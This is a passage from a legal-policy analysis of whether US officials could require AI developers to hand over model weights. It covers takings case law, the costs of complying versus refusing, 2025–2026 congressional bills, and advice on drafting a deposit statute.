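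Suing to stop a deposit can also block a claim for compensation. A federal statute bars the Court of Federal Claims from hearing a case while the plaintiff has another pending against the government on substantially the same facts. In *United States v. Tohono O'odham Nation* (2011), the Supreme Court held that this applies even if the plaintiff seeks different kinds of relief in the two cases. A developer that sues to stop a deposit, loses an early ruling and hands over the copy may have to end that case before it can claim compensation.

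Arguing that officials had no power to impose the condition can undercut a developer's claim for compensation, because a taking requires that they acted with the government's authority. The Federal Circuit eased this conflict in *Del-Rio Drilling Programs v. United States* (1998), holding that officials acting within the general scope of their duties can take property even if their decision was unlawful. A deposit that a licensing officer demanded would probably meet the authority requirement, but one that a presidential adviser with no official role in licensing obtained informally might not.

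If officials had demanded money, the developer would have a simpler claim. In *Clapp v. United States* (1954), the Court of Claims ordered a refund of fees that maritime officials had charged for approving sales of ships to foreign buyers, because the officials had no authority to charge them. But that kind of claim recovers money, and the nearest equivalent for weights is an order that the government delete its copy. A district court might grant that order, but nobody outside the government could easily check that it had been followed.

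In the running example, waiting for a grid connection costs the developer $25 million a month, and handing over a usable copy costs it $96 million. If it has a 40% chance of recovering the full $96 million later, handing over the copy costs it about $58 million on average. Even if the developer were certain to win an injunction, refusing would cost less only if the court acted within about ten weeks, and most cases take far longer.

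### The 2025 bill that names weights

A statute would solve the government's most basic problem, the lack of authority. The U.S. Senate bill from Hawley and Blumenthal would authorise the Energy Department to request model weights for a testing programme.

The bill's duty to provide materials and its fine of at least $1 million a day apply even to a developer that has only begun a training run, so a developer could not avoid them by keeping its model off the market. In the running example, where a testing copy costs the developer $18 million, refusing would cost more than complying after 18 days at the minimum fine.

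A developer that refused could fight the fine by arguing directly that the government was ordering it to give up property, without needing the unconstitutional conditions doctrine. Valancourt argued much the same when the Copyright Office threatened to fine it for keeping its books. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2013), the first of the Hornes' two Supreme Court victories, the justices allowed the raisin growers to raise a takings argument as a defence to a fine without paying it first.

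The government's best reply is that the bill covers only materials "necessary to carry out the program", which mainly tests for dangers such as loss of control. That makes the demand resemble an inspection, but the bill does not require officials to delete the weights after testing, keep them secret or pay for them. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, and the bill does not specify what would then happen to the copies. The bill also requires the programme to develop oversight options that include "potential nationalization", which the developer's lawyers would certainly cite.

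### The bills of 2026

The later proposals rely on evaluators. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, seven weeks after the discussion draft it came from, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. Under the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), large developers must publish how they secure unpublished weights against unauthorised transfer, and unauthorised access to those weights counts as a critical safety incident. The bill's definitions, rulemaking provisions and framework requirements contain no duty to deposit a copy of the weights.

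Under the July bill, private organisations licensed by the Commerce Department would assess very large developers, defined as those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The department would have to set up a process for protecting trade secrets. The developer in the running example would not be assessed if its $1 billion model accounted for most of its AI spending.

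Two further proposals and a revised FRONTIER Act were before Congress by early December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

- Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service dates to December 3, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Independent organisations would do the checking.
- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act also relies on independent organisations, and sets no binding federal safety standards.
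- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used or released them.

The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) adds that the SAFE AI Act would include civil penalties, emergency powers over dangerous models, and due process. None of these accounts mentions a duty to deposit weights. That is only moderate evidence that the Act would impose no such duty, because a summary could easily omit a clause about what evaluators may copy or take away.

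If evaluators can test a model inside the company, officials will have trouble explaining why they also need their own copy. Permanent evaluators would intrude more than occasional visitors, and a developer might argue, as the farmers did in *Cedar Point*, that the government had occupied part of its premises. But federal inspectors already work full time at nuclear power plants, and *Cedar Point* left room for reasonable safety inspections.

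The MONITOR Act could create more difficulty over weights than the SAFE AI Act, even if its text never mentions them. Once a developer needs approval to sell a model to Americans, officials have a valuable new benefit to offer in return for weights. Congress could prevent this by listing the conditions the regulator may attach to approval, or by expressly ruling out a requirement to deposit weights.

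### Drafting a deposit law that might survive

Musser's advice to legislators who want AI companies to disclose secrets is mainly about disclosure to the public, but two of the suggestions also apply to a requirement to deposit model weights. The law should state clearly what officials may do with the information and give companies a way to claim compensation.

The advice about clear notice comes from *Monsanto*, where the company lost its claim for data it had submitted after Congress warned that the EPA might share it. Some scholars conclude that a company has no claim unless the government promised secrecy. Others reply that a law requiring companies to forfeit their secrets for a licence is an unconstitutional condition, even if it gives clear notice.

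The second group has the better argument, at least for a usable copy. In *Palazzolo v. Rhode Island* (2001), the Supreme Court held that a landowner does not lose a takings claim just because the restriction was already in force when he acquired the land. Otherwise a state could abolish property rights by waiting for the property to change hands. The raisin growers also had plenty of notice, since the rules they broke dated from 1949, but they still won. Notice weakens a claim under the *Penn Central* test, where expectations matter, but it does not change whether the government has appropriated property.

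A statute is safer if it provides a route to compensation. Musser notes that the First Circuit struck down the whole Massachusetts tobacco law, which had no such route, while in *Monsanto* the Supreme Court accepted a system that required companies to go through arbitration before suing. Congress starts from a stronger position than Massachusetts did, because companies can seek compensation under the Tucker Act unless Congress withdraws that remedy. A specialist panel would still be useful, since few judges have had to value an asset that becomes obsolete as quickly as an AI model.

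Congress could not give the panel final authority to decide what counts as a loss. In *Monongahela Navigation Co. v. United States* (1893), the government wanted to take a privately owned lock and dam in Pennsylvania, and Congress had barred payment for the owner's right to collect tolls. The Supreme Court held that courts, not Congress, decide what compensation is just. Developers could raise the same objection to a law that paid them for the risk of a leak but not for lost sales to federal agencies.

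A careful statute would therefore treat the three kinds of copy differently. It would let officials take a testing copy only when they could not run the test on the developer's machines, and it would give the developer a hearing before the files left its premises and set a date for deleting them. A sealed copy would go to an independent custodian, and the statute would list the few events that would allow it to be opened. The statute would require payment for a usable copy.

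*Sheetz* applies the land-use test to legislatures as well as agencies, so even a careful statute could not require a developer to deposit its weights in return for a permit to fill a wetland, because the deposit has nothing to do with the wetland. Congress also could not make selling software to Americans a special privilege merely by calling it one. A more direct option is for Congress to authorise an agency to take a copy of the weights and pay the market price. The developer could still dispute the price, and perhaps the way officials examined the files, but it could no longer complain that the government was taking its weights without paying.

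### The three forms compared

| Form of the demand | Legal strength | Speed | Chance of a challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal request | Sound if the developer really agreed, very weak if officials threatened it | Hours or days | Low |
| Term in a licence, contract or permit | Good for a contract, poor for a wetlands permit, uncertain for an export licence | Weeks or months | Moderate, and lower if the developer needs the same agency again |
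| Statute | Good if it limits officials' use of the copy and pays for it | Probably years | Almost certain |

The figures for speed are rough, but the differences are large. OpenAI changed its release plans without a formal order, while the Hawley–Blumenthal bill had still not passed more than a year after it was introduced. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after enactment, by which time developers would have replaced the models that worried its sponsors. An administration in a hurry will be tempted to ask informally, even though a statute would give it a much stronger case in court.

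Developers' behaviour so far encourages that choice. xAI sued California over a disclosure law, while Anthropic negotiated with the Commerce Department over the June export order. One difference is that California does not decide who gets export licences. Another is that a trade association can challenge a statute for all its members, whereas a company contesting a private request usually has to identify itself to the officials who made it.
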